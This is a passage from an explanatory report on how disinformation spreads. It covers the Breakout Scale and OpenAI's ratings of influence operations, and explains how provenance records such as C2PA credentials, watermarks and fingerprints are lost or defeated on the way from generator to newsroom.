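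The models also omit any place the researchers could not observe. Hanley and Durumeric had to leave out Telegram channels that were private, deleted or censored. Zannettou and colleagues had no data from Facebook, television or private messages, and warn that material from 4chan may travel as screenshots, which a search for links cannot find. The background rate includes some of this outside influence but does not identify its source. If a viewer saw a story on Fox News and tweeted a link to it, the model could not distinguish that tweet from one by someone who found the article on their own.

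### Stories that start at the top

*Network Propaganda* (2018), by Benkler, Faris and Roberts, challenged the assumption in much of the research on information laundering that stories climb from the fringe. It examined millions of news stories published around the 2016 election and during Trump's first year in office, and concluded that Trump and partisan media such as Fox News and Breitbart had done more to spread falsehoods than Russian trolls or commercial fake-news sites had. *Mail-In Voter Fraud* (2020), by Benkler and others, reached a similar conclusion based on 55,000 online stories, five million tweets and 75,000 Facebook posts. Attention to the false claim that postal voting causes widespread fraud usually rose after Trump or other Republican leaders talked about it. Mass media carried their words to the public, while social media played a secondary part.

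This is strong evidence about who popularizes a claim, but weaker evidence about who came up with it. Coverage peaks after a president's statement even if he got the idea from an obscure account, as apparently happened with the Los Angeles election rumour that DiResta traced.

Kate Starbird's work on what she calls participatory disinformation covers both directions. In *Influence and Improvisation* (2023), Starbird, DiResta and DeButts describe how politicians and media figures told their supporters to expect a stolen election in 2020. Supporters looked for signs of fraud and posted what they found, often in good faith. In Arizona, for example, some voters saw the ink of felt-tip pens bleed through their ballots and wrongly concluded that their votes would not count. Influencers spread these posts, and politicians then cited them as proof. Someone who traced only the pen story would see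 it rise from ordinary voters to national figures and miss that national figures had prompted the search for fraud.

Even for the biological weapons story, the direction of spread is unclear. Russian officials had made similar allegations about former Soviet countries for years. But according to Waight and colleagues, the claim about Ukraine was circulating on American social media the day after the invasion, well before Russia's defence ministry presented its supposed evidence on 6 March 2022. They suggest that the claim's spread there may have shown the Kremlin that the story had a Western audience and encouraged a larger campaign.

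The fringe-to-mainstream model fits operations such as Storm-1516, which need to hide a story's origin, but it fits much less well when a politician is willing to be the source. Counting both as laundering would overstate the power of anonymous accounts.

### The Breakout Scale

A simpler approach is to record how far an operation got, without estimating who influenced whom. Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, proposed the Breakout Scale for this purpose in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution. "Breakout" means that material spreads beyond the community where the operators put it. The categories are:

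1. The material stays on one platform, with no breakout.
2. It appears on several platforms without breaking out, or breaks out on only one.
3. It breaks out on several platforms, but mainstream media do not pick it up.
4. Mainstream media carry it.
5. Prominent people, such as politicians or celebrities, repeat it.
6. It leads to a change of policy or some other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

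OpenAI rates many of the operations it bans, and the table gives ten of these ratings. They come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), its February 2025 report, and the February and August 2026 reports on Fish Food, No Bell, Trolling Stone and the International Burke Institute.

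| Operation | Date of rating | What it did | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | June 2026 | Posts from China criticising American technology policy | One |
| Iranian "nexus" | February 2025 | Tweets and articles for two known Iranian operations | Low two |
| High Five | June 2025 | Comments praising the Philippine president | Two |
| Stop News | October 2025 | Pro-Russian articles and videos aimed at Africa and Britain | Two, lowered from three |
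| Sneer Review | June 2025 | Posts and comments serving Chinese interests | Low three, if the engagement was real |
| International Burke Institute | August 2026 | Promotion of a pro-Russian "expert community" | Low three |
| Fish Food | February 2026 | Comments for Rybar and other accounts | Top of three |
| No Bell | February 2026 | Pro-Russian articles on African news sites | Low four |
| Trolling Stone | February 2026 | Articles defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Low four |
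| Sponsored Discontent | February 2025 | Anti-American articles on Latin American news sites | Four |

An operation can reach a higher category without a larger audience. High Five had at least one TikTok video with over a million views, though some of those may have been fake. It stayed in category two because OpenAI saw little evidence that real people were sharing its content. Trolling Stone reached category four because a few regional news sites published its articles, although hardly anyone reacted to its Facebook posts.

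The three operations in category four got there by placing articles directly on news sites, not through social media, and at least one may have paid for placement. In Sponsored Discontent, somebody in China used ChatGPT to translate and expand Chinese articles into Spanish, and news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published them, often on the same day. One site labelled an article as sponsored, and the user also had ChatGPT translate what seemed to be references to receipts from a news organisation. OpenAI chose category four because the sites have many readers, but it could not find out how many people read these articles. An advertisement and a front-page investigation can therefore get the same rating, although only the investigation is evidence that an editor believed the story.

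The ratings also depend on evidence that the operators can fake. OpenAI first put Stop News in category three because the operation seemed to have "information partnerships" with British websites. VIGINUM and other researchers then found that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add material to those sites without the owners' knowledge, and OpenAI lowered the rating. In Sneer Review, the operators generated 220 comments for a TikTok video that displayed only 199 comments, so they probably wrote most of the visible discussion themselves.

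### Which operations get counted

Three of these ten operations reached mainstream media, but that share is not a success rate, because OpenAI can rate only operations that used its models and that its investigators noticed. OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, according to the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, but that total includes scams and hacking as well as propaganda. OpenAI may never notice an operator who runs an open model on a private computer, as CopyCop's apparently did. Storm-1516 is missing from the table, even though JD Vance's use of its story about Zelensky's yachts would seem to put it in category five.

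Detection can also cut an operation short, which would make the operations in OpenAI's sample look less successful than those that nobody stops. Sneer Review was in its early stages when OpenAI banned its accounts, so nobody knows how far it would have spread. OpenAI also has an interest of its own in some cases. Accounts connected with Tech and Tariffs had spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data, though OpenAI still gave that campaign the lowest rating.

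Operators' own records could provide a better denominator. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had the chatbot edit reports on covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign politicians, which the user called "cyber special operations". According to OpenAI, one report counted more than 50,000 posts by a single unit on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3 percent, had received more than 300 shares or comments. The unit had reason to make itself look successful, and some of that engagement may have come from its own accounts, so the real rate could be lower.

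Histories of famous cases have the opposite problem, because people tend to write about the stories that succeeded. Researchers have studied Operation Denver for decades, but hardly anyone has heard of the thousands of other stories that, by Mitrokhin's count, the KGB planted in the Indian press.

The measured success rate also depends on whether a researcher counts stories or operations. If each fabricated story independently had a 2 percent chance of reaching a mainstream outlet, an operation that planted 100 of them would have about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once. Because the Breakout Scale rates an operation by the furthest point it reached, an operation can receive a high rating even if nearly all its stories failed.

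The most useful samples start with everything an operation is known to have planted and follow each item, whether or not it spread. Bloomberg's list of Storm-1516 stories comes closest to this. But even a list like this will leave out some of the fakes that spread least, because a fake that nobody shared is the hardest kind to find.

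## How a file loses the record of its origin

Researchers have to infer a fake's path from posting times and near-copies because files rarely arrive with a record of where they have been. An AI generator can create such a record by attaching Content Credentials to a file and hiding a watermark in the picture or sound. Its operator can also store a fingerprint of the file in a database, so that people who find a copy can look it up. But a video that was fully documented when it was generated can still reach a newsroom the next day with no readable record, even though nobody tried to remove it.

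### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, news organisations, social media companies and AI developers, writes the specification for Content Credentials. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the specification, points out that it is an industry project and not a government or international standard. The technical name for a credential is a manifest, and C2PA (2025) divides it into three parts:

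- **Assertions** are statements about the file, such as which tool created it and what edits followed.
- The **claim** lists the assertions and connects them to the signer.
- The **claim signature** is a digital signature that reveals any later change to the claim.

The C2PA specification gives the example of a photograph. The camera records its own details, the location, a thumbnail and a hash of the image data as assertions. The hash is a short string that changes completely if any of that data changes. The camera then uses a secret key to sign a claim that lists the assertions, and embeds the assertions, claim and signature in the image file as a manifest. An AI generator follows the same steps but records that a model created the picture.

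A certificate links the secret key to the company or device that holds it. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to confirm that a banking site belongs to the bank. To check a photograph, software verifies the signature, confirms that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's list, and recalculates the hash. If the new hash differs from the one in the manifest, the file has changed since it was signed.

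A C2PA manifest separates assertions that the signer makes from those that the signing software has merely gathered, such as a caption that somebody typed in. A valid signature therefore shows that nobody has changed the caption since signing, but not that the camera's maker vouches for it. A manifest without a trusted time stamp stops being valid when the signing certificate expires.

The hash makes tampering easy to detect, but it also makes the record fragile. Social media platforms usually compress and resize uploads, which changes nearly all the data even when the picture looks the same. If a platform kept the old manifest on the compressed copy, the hash would no longer match. C2PA lets the platform preserve the history by signing a new manifest that names the uploaded file as an "ingredient" and records the resizing, but the platform has to take this extra step.

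### Hidden watermarks

A hidden watermark needs an encoder, which slightly changes the pixels or sound in a pattern that people don't notice, and a matching decoder, which looks for that pattern later. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes how Google applies its watermark to a finished picture, a method that works with any image generator. Other methods add the pattern while the model is making the picture. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that one of these, Tree-Ring, was still over 90 percent accurate after cropping had removed 90 percent of the pixels. But such methods require access to the model, and Tree-Ring works only with a particular type of image generator.

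Watermarks hold little information. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares image watermarks, many of which carry between 30 and 100 bits. A hundred bits can hold about a dozen letters of text, which is enough for a serial number but not for a list of edits. Designers could fit in a longer message, but it might be easier to disrupt, and strengthening the signal may make the watermark visible.

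The decoder measures how closely a picture fits the expected watermark pattern, and its operator has to choose the threshold for counting a match. A low threshold catches more watermarks that compression has damaged, but it also flags more pictures that never had one.

False alarms matter most when watermarked files are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 files have a watermark, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will flag 900 files correctly and 990 incorrectly, so fewer than half of its alarms will be right. Jia and colleagues use these rates for AI detectors in general, but the arithmetic is the same for watermarks. If the false alarm rate were 0.1 percent and the detector still caught the same 900 files, it would wrongly flag only 99, and about 90 percent of its alarms would be right. In practice, the stricter threshold needed for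 that rate would probably cause the detector to miss some of the 900. Google's engineers also had to decide when their detector should give no answer, which is sensible for scores near the threshold.

Whether a watermark survives depends heavily on how the picture is changed. In one benchmark, with the false alarm rate set at 0.1 percent, a watermark called VINE-R remained detectable in 96.5 percent of images after edits to part of the picture, but in 36.3 percent after an AI tool had turned the images into videos. A related version that alters the picture less did worse in both tests, at 94.6 and 25.4 percent. Calling a watermark "robust" therefore means little without specifying which changes it survives.

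### Fingerprints and recovered manifests

A fingerprint is calculated from the picture itself, so it adds nothing to the file that a platform could strip. The perceptual hashes that researchers use to group copies of a picture are one kind. The generator's operator stores a fingerprint of the original, and anyone who later finds a copy can calculate that copy's fingerprint and search for the closest entry. But the search will fail if nobody registered the original, and someone who runs an open model on a private computer has no reason to register anything.

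Two different pictures can also have closely matching fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person review each result. For that review, the database must keep a small copy of each picture, which takes far more storage than a fingerprint. Video may need fingerprints for every frame as well as for the sound. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), concludes that fingerprints are useful to investigators but too uncertain for automatic verification.

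Combining these methods can recover a manifest that a platform has removed:

1. The generator signs a manifest, embeds it in the picture and stores a second copy online.
2. The generator also puts a serial number in the picture as a hidden watermark.
3. A platform strips the embedded manifest.
4. Somebody runs the platform's copy through a decoder, which extracts the serial number and uses it to find the stored manifest.
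5. The software compares the hash in that manifest with the copy.

If the platform removed only the metadata, the picture's hash still matches the one in the recovered manifest, and the recovery is complete. If the platform also compressed the picture, the hashes no longer match, so the manifest shows where an earlier version came from but cannot rule out later edits. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, and found that only 20 could confirm a file's history with high confidence. All 20 required a valid manifest with a matching hash.

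Young and colleagues suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results, because ordinary users may trust weaker ones too much. Weaker results can still help a newsroom. If a picture's watermark leads to a manifest that records the original as AI-generated, an editor has a strong reason to hold the picture back, even if compression has changed the hash. The manifest may include a small copy of the original, which the editor can compare with the picture.

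Recovery also depends on someone keeping the stored manifests available. C2PA runs no central repository, and in September 2025 its members were still discussing how software should find the right repository. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how the company began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026, alongside Content Credentials. If the credentials disappear, the watermark can still show that the image came from OpenAI, but it carries much less detail.

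### What happens on upload

Journalists and researchers have tested uploading more than any other handoff. Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight stripped the credentials, including platforms whose owners help run C2PA. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and viewers had to open the video's description to learn that it was "altered or synthetic content". A test of one video can't reliably show how often platforms strip credentials.

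Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, tested labels on a larger scale the same autumn. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them (about 33 percent). Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55 percent. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool. Google and Meta often failed to label material made with their own tools.

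In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The results varied with the platform, the tool that made the file and the device that uploaded it.

IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains much of this variation. Meta's generator used an ordinary metadata field to record that its pictures were synthetic, while OpenAI and Google put this information in a C2PA manifest. LinkedIn apparently read the manifests but not the ordinary field, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest checked both but could interpret only OpenAI's simpler manifests, so it recognised files from Meta and OpenAI but not Google. Each platform therefore recognised two of the three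 companies' files, which fits their shared score of 67 percent. IPTC recommends that generators use both methods.

In the newest test, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used ten AI tools on 21 September 2026 to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded all 17 to Instagram, TikTok and X, and uploaded to YouTube the eight videos it could accept. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

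| Test | Material | Platforms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video | 8 | All stripped the credentials, 1 disclosed that the video was synthetic |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | 5 | 33% labelled |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 files from 3 companies | 5 | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from 10 tools | 4 | 61% labelled, from 41% on X to 82% on Instagram |

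The rise from 33 to 61 percent does not mean that labelling nearly doubled, because the tests used different tools and platforms. Indicator left out X, which had the lowest rate in September, and Rijsbosch and colleagues left out LinkedIn and Pinterest, which had the highest in March. Some of their 17 files came from tools that Indicator's second audit did not use, and two of those files had no machine-readable signal.

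Some changes look real. In March Instagram apparently ignored C2PA manifests, but by September it labelled every file from OpenAI and Gemini. YouTube had recognised all of OpenAI's material in March but missed the one OpenAI video in September. The researchers had made that video through OpenAI's developer site, which could explain the difference.

### Why a label does not show that the record survived

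A platform can read a video's manifest during the upload, label the post, and then discard the manifest. This counts as a success in the test, even though the label exists only on the platform and anyone who downloads the video gets a file without the manifest. A platform can also leave a usable watermark in a file without ever checking for it.

Labels can even appear when a file never had a machine-readable record. The two files from a tool called Luma had only a visible watermark, but Instagram labelled the image and YouTube labelled the video. YouTube introduced its own AI detection system in May 2026, which may be how it recognised the clip. Without the Luma files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65 percent. That figure is a better measure of how well platforms respond to standard signals, but it still doesn't measure how many signals remain in the file.

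To see which signals survived posting, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the posts and checked them again where they could. Most of the original signals were gone, but those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could detect remained. This is encouraging for hidden watermarks, but only four of the 17 files had contained a SynthID watermark, and only one of the four was a video. The researchers also downloaded the YouTube copies through the uploader's own account, which ordinary viewers cannot do.

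TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into downloadable files, both as ordinary metadata and as Content Credentials, while YouTube did so only for some posts. Another platform could therefore recognise a TikTok download as AI-generated even after the generator's own manifest had disappeared.

Platforms label much less of the AI content that people post. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts and examined 500 of them by hand. Among the examined posts that came from searches such as "war", "police" and "Trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which platforms had labelled. The test files had come straight from the generator, whereas many of the real posts may have passed through other accounts first or come from tools that add no record of origin. The true share of labelled deepfakes is uncertain, partly because the researchers will have missed the most convincing ones.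 Platforms had also labelled five posts in which the researchers found no clear sign of AI.

### One video on its way to a newsroom

In the September test, a video made with Google's Gemini had a signed manifest, a SynthID watermark and a visible mark when it left the generator. The table traces a hypothetical Gemini video of an explosion from the generator to a newsroom, assuming that Google has also put the video's fingerprint in a database.

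| Handoff | Manifest | Hidden watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download from the generator | Intact | Intact | Matches |
| Upload to a platform | Usually missing from the platform's copy | Probably detectable | Close match |
| Screen recording | Missing | Possibly detectable | Close match unless borders or cropping change the picture |
| Repost on a second platform | Missing | Weaker | Less certain after trimming or captions |
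| Newsroom's editing system | Missing | Uncertain | Useful only if the newsroom can search the database |

Even the first row depends on the tool. According to The Washington Post, the developers' version of Sora added no Content Credentials in October 2025. A video from OpenAI's developer site did have them in September 2026, but Google's checker found no SynthID watermark in it. OpenAI says it adds hidden watermarks to its images and audio, but its help page does not mention video. If a Sora clip loses its manifest, a newsroom might therefore have less evidence of its origin than it would for a Gemini clip.

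Each platform compresses and resizes uploaded videos in its own way. *Bridging the Gap* (Montibeller, 2025) estimated each platform's settings from a small number of uploaded videos, then used them to imitate the processing on a large collection. Deepfake detectors trained on the imitations did about as well as detectors trained on videos actually uploaded to the platforms. Watermark designers could use the same approach to test whether a signal survives this processing, without uploading thousands of clips.

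A viewer who likes the clip may record the screen instead of downloading the file. The phone then makes a new video of what is on the display, without the old file's metadata. If the platform's AI label was outside the recorded area, it is lost too. The hidden watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the picture, but cropping, noise and compression can weaken it.

The viewer then posts the recording on another platform, perhaps after cutting it to ten seconds and adding music. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* notes that a video watermark has to withstand compression, trimming and changes in timing. The second platform finds no manifest and may well show no label, even if the first platform labelled the clip correctly.

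A video may combine generated and camera footage and have a new soundtrack by the time a newsroom copies it into its editing system. Jia and colleagues use a case like this to show why one label is not enough. For example, a watermark in the pictures doesn't show where the new sound came from. Editing systems often convert video to another format, so the newsroom should check the file it received before converting it and ask the sender for an earlier copy. A visible mark may be the only clue left, as it was in the Sora clip that ZDF aired with its watermark showing.

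The newsroom learns very little if the checks find nothing. OpenAI warns in its developer guide that a "not detected" result does not rule out AI, because the file may have lost its signals or come from another company's model. OpenAI also designed its public checker for images, audio and PDFs, so it would be little use for this video. Genuine eyewitness video usually arrives without a record of its origin too.

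### How losses add up

Jia and colleagues define a signal's durability as the chance that a checker can still recover it after processing on a particular route, given that it was recoverable beforehand. For a route with several handoffs, the overall durability is the product of the chances at each step.

After the download, the explosion video goes through four handoffs. If each independently keeps the metadata half the time, the share of files that arrive with it is

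0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6 percent.

Even a fairly reliable system can lose many records over a long route. If a file goes through four handoffs and each preserves its metadata 90 percent of the time, about 66 percent of files will arrive with their metadata (0.9⁴ = 0.656). For 90 percent to arrive with it, each handoff would have to preserve it about 97.4 percent of the time.

These figures assume that each handoff is independent of the others, which is unrealistic because platforms' software follows fixed rules and usually treats similar files the same way. Suppose that half of all files pass only through services that always keep metadata, and the other half only through services that always strip it. The average survival rate per handoff is still 50 percent, but half of the files arrive with their metadata instead of 6 percent. If every file instead passes through two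 services that keep metadata and two that strip it, the average is again 50 percent, but no files arrive with their metadata.

The screen recording alone ensures that the explosion video loses its manifest, even if every other service preserves it. In October 2025, uploading the video to any of the eight platforms that the *Post* tested would also have removed the manifest. Improving one platform helps only the files that keep their manifests everywhere else.

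The assumption fails for watermarks in a different way, because damage builds up. A watermark that barely survives the first compression is more likely to fail at the second than a fresh one. Testing new files with a single upload, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did, will therefore tend to overestimate how many watermarks survive a second or third platform.

The route a file takes also depends on why someone is sharing it. A person forwarding a clip to a friend will use whatever is quickest, but someone who wants to hide its origin can choose a tool that adds no record. The average survival rate of origin records across all AI videos would therefore probably overstate the rate for videos used to deceive newsrooms.

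## What provenance standards and labelling laws can stop

People who want to deceive can avoid tools that leave a record, so marking synthetic files will always miss some of the most harmful ones. The alternative is to mark genuine files, and Young and colleagues expect attention to shift from labelling AI output to certifying camera recordings. Either way, someone has to sign the file, platforms have to preserve the record, and an editor has to read it.

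### Signing at the camera and by the publisher

A camera that signs its pictures protects the handoff from the photographer to the newsroom. Young and colleagues list Google's Pixel 10 phone, the Nikon Z6 III, the Leica M11-P and Canon's EOS R1 and R5 Mark II among the devices that can do this. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) adds Sony to the list and dates the first such camera, a Leica, to 2023. The list is incomplete, but most of the devices on it are expensive professional equipment, and eyewitnesses film with whatever phone they already own.

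A publisher's signature protects a later handoff, from the newsroom to the public. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, keeps a list of signing certificates belonging to news organisations whose identity it has confirmed. The publishers then sign their own material. According to IPTC (2024), the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the German broadcaster WDR had certificates when the list launched. IPTC has since added Deutsche Welle, AFP, France Télévisions, the Norwegian news agency NTB and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

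The list shows which organisations can sign their work, but not how much of it they sign. Some of the tools are still new. Unified Streaming, which sells software to broadcasters, planned to demonstrate signing for streamed video at a trade fair in 2026. Its press release quotes a streaming architect at WDR who calls C2PA "a promising technical foundation", which sounds more like a trial than routine use.

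Publishers' digital signatures could help most against cloned news sites. Storm-1516's operators copied the *Daily Express*'s name and design for their story about Friedrich Merz, but they could not have copied a secret signing key. But readers would notice a missing signature only if the real newspaper signed everything and their browser or social media app showed whether a page was signed. Signatures also don't help when a real publisher runs a false story, since *The Nation* in Nigeria could truthfully have signed its article about Olena Zelenska and Cartier.

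### Keeping the record on platforms

Platforms control how a file passes from the person who posts it to everyone who finds it there, including reporters. They label some AI content but discard most of the provenance signals in it. All four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues audited now let users label their own posts, though X does not require it and Instagram's requirement leaves out still images. Instagram and YouTube show some labels only in the post's description, one or two taps away. The deepfakes that the researchers found in searches on sensitive subjects had a median of 160,000 views, and most had no label from the platform.

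IPTC reports that its managing director, Brendan Quinn, argues that platforms have the engineers to adopt C2PA immediately and lack only the will. Instagram's improvement between March and September 2026 partly supports his view. But even a willing platform cannot preserve metadata that was removed before upload. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that saving an AI-generated video to his laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many platforms rely on. Cropping also defeated the labels.

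Official data does not show how well platforms label synthetic content either. The EU keeps a public database of platforms' moderation decisions, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter it for labelling decisions by these four platforms, so outsiders have to run their own tests.

### Checking credentials in the newsroom

A newsroom that checks credentials when material arrives protects the last handoff before publication. Software can read a manifest in a moment, so even a large agency could check every incoming picture. Free tools include the Content Credentials Verify website and an online verifier described in IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme*.

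There is little field evidence on what such checks catch. The closest case is probably ANP's examination of the SalamPix files, but ANP examined them only after Belga's warning, when the pictures were already in its database. Young and colleagues expect that, until C2PA becomes more common, most files will have no manifest, no readable watermark and no matching fingerprint, so a routine check would usually find nothing.

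### The ZDF clip, the SalamPix pictures and the invented columnist

ZDF's Sora clip already carried a visible mark, so a credential would have added little for a person who had overlooked or ignored the mark, but it could have helped software detect the clip. An editing system could block any file with an AI signal until an editor records a journalistic reason for using it, which ZDF's rules already required. Even if the correspondent had chosen the clip knowingly, her colleagues would also have seen the warning. But this only works if the system can read the signal, and every platform in *The Washington Post*'s test had stripped Sora's credentials. Without them, the software would have had to recognise the visible mark.

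The report's other misleading clip dated from 2022, a year before Leica's first signing camera, so it almost certainly had no credentials.

SalamPix was a trusted supplier and could have signed its own files. But the signature would only have proved that SalamPix supplied the pictures, which was already clear from the correct credit line. An identity check might not have kept the AI-generated pictures out either, because SalamPix was a real agency. A signature from the camera would have been much more useful. If Abaca had required one for news photographs, somebody would have had to forge it for each AI-generated picture. But the rule would also have excluded genuine work by any Iranian photographer whose older camera could not sign files.

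Dr Manuel Godsin's articles were text, so no camera could have attached provenance data to them. Young and colleagues note that C2PA can attach secure metadata to text only in certain formats, such as PDFs and Office documents, and that paraphrasing can defeat a text watermark. A South African newspaper could have signed the page carrying his column, but the signature would have correctly identified the newspaper and might have made Godsin more believable.

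### What a valid credential guarantees

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, an independent analyst and an employee of the US National Security Agency examined the C2PA specification for security flaws. They found that it makes only two security promises:

- Checking software can detect tampering with the credential.
- Checking software can detect changes to the parts of the file that the signature covers.

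It does not guarantee that the recorded time is correct, that two checking programs will agree, or that the whole file is unchanged. The researchers consider all five properties essential and argue that C2PA currently provides none of them.

Their best example is the Nikon Z6 III, which the photographer Adam Horshack showed could be made to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked its certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checking program still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. The specification makes revocation checks optional. The stated reason is privacy, since an online query to a certificate's issuer can reveal what someone is examining. The critics reply that downloading a list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the specification forbids that method.

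They also replaced the time stamp on a signed image without triggering a warning. This works because the time stamp covers the signature, but the signed data does not refer to the time stamp. In a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, they changed the location, which the phone stores in a part of the file that the signature does not cover. An approved checker displayed the false location. These faults are serious for newsrooms because a wrong date or place alone can turn a genuine picture into false evidence.

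Genuine files can also fail provenance checks. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. American law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months, so a genuine record could fail the check while officials are still required to keep it.

The critics say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, include some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addresses none of their concerns. Supporters of the standard point to its certification programme. According to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up*, since 2026 only certified hardware and software can produce signatures that count as trusted. The critics object that certification rests largely on what companies report about their own products, and that nobody examines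 the code.

Young and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, one of C2PA's founders, conceded a good deal in their study, which came out before this critique. They conclude that ordinary offline cameras cannot provide high-confidence records without secure hardware, because whoever controls a device may be able to make it sign false statements. Phones are easier to secure than personal computers, because the owner of a computer can alter almost any program on it. They recommend certificates that show how secure the signing device was, which version 2.3 allows.

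The critics conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism. Editors should not treat a valid credential as proof, but the critics' conclusion is too strict for those who use it as one piece of evidence and still call the photographer. So far, Storm-1516's operators have had little reason to forge credentials, because hardly anyone asks for them.

### When the credential and the picture disagree

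A credential can mislead people without being forged. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image generator, and gave each a hidden watermark that identified it as AI-made. They then signed the images with a manifest that recorded only an edit in a photo program. The specification allowed them to leave out the field that would have disclosed the use of AI.

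The Content Credentials Verify website described the researchers' example as human-edited and did not mention AI, even though the watermark was intact. Its only warning was about their home-made certificate, and a picture exported from a commercial photo program would not trigger that warning. Someone could accidentally produce the same contradiction by opening an AI-generated picture in such a program, making a small change and exporting it.

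The researchers propose checking the manifest and the watermark together. If a valid manifest does not mention AI but the detector finds an AI watermark, the software flags the file. This check caught all 2,000 contradictory files, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. It raised no false alarms on 1,500 other files.

The researchers got the perfect score under favourable conditions. They had chosen the watermark themselves, knew what message to look for, and tested fairly mild damage to still images. A newsroom would need detectors for several companies' watermarks and would learn nothing from them about a picture without a watermark. The comparison is still worth making, because it takes little effort once a newsroom has both tools.

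Young and colleagues describe the opposite trick, which makes a genuine photograph look synthetic. An attacker uses an AI tool to change a trivial detail in a real picture, and the tool truthfully records that AI altered the image. A simple checker then reports only that the picture is AI-modified, which gives people who dislike what it shows a reason to dismiss it. This is a new way to exploit the liar's dividend. Nemecek and colleagues' check would not solve this, because its categories do not separate a wholly synthetic picture from a real one with a small AI edit.

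Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers the original picture and marking the area that changed. That is better than a rule based on the size of the edit. In the sharpened frame of Alex Pretti, the AI's change to the object in his hand covered a small part of the picture but altered what people thought had happened.

### Genuine pictures without credentials

As credentials become more common, people may grow more suspicious of pictures that lack them. Young and colleagues give this warning about footage of human rights abuses, which witnesses often record without access to suitable tools.

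Suppose that one news picture in a thousand is fake, that no fake has a trusted signature, and that 95 percent of genuine pictures do. These are invented figures, and the adoption rate is far above today's. Only about 2 percent of the unsigned pictures would be fake:

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.0196.

An editor who rejected every unsigned picture would discard about 50 genuine ones for each fake. If only 5 percent of genuine pictures had signatures, the editor would learn almost nothing from a missing signature. In either case, the editor would do better to look for other evidence than to reject a picture because it is unsigned.

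Witnesses may also need to hide who they are, because a record of the time and exact location could help police find the person who filmed a shooting or a protest. C2PA therefore lets some data, such as the location, stay outside the signature so that people can remove it later. The critics used this feature to insert a false location. They propose additional signatures to allow safe removal, which seems better than either exposing the witness or leaving the location open to forgery.

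Young and colleagues consider signing content in a secure data centre the most reliable method, but acknowledge that this is neither possible nor desirable in many high-risk situations. People filming during an internet shutdown would have to sign their footage on their own devices, which provide weaker guarantees. If platforms showed only content with the strongest credentials, these witnesses' footage would be among the first to be hidden.

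### What labels do to belief and sharing

In their summary of earlier research, Rijsbosch and colleagues report that labels can help people recognise AI content and can counter misinformation. They also report that labels can reduce belief in true claims that use AI-generated material, and increase belief in misleading AI content that has no label.

In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi tested how AI labels affect readers' responses to headlines, with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them. This happened whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it, so AI labels also reduce trust in accurate headlines. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

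The best-known evidence on unlabelled items concerns fact-checkers' warnings. For *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines carried warnings, participants said they would consider sharing 29.8 percent of the false ones. When some false headlines carried warnings, the figure fell to 16.1 percent for those but rose to 36.2 percent for the false headlines without them. Participants apparently took a missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the story.

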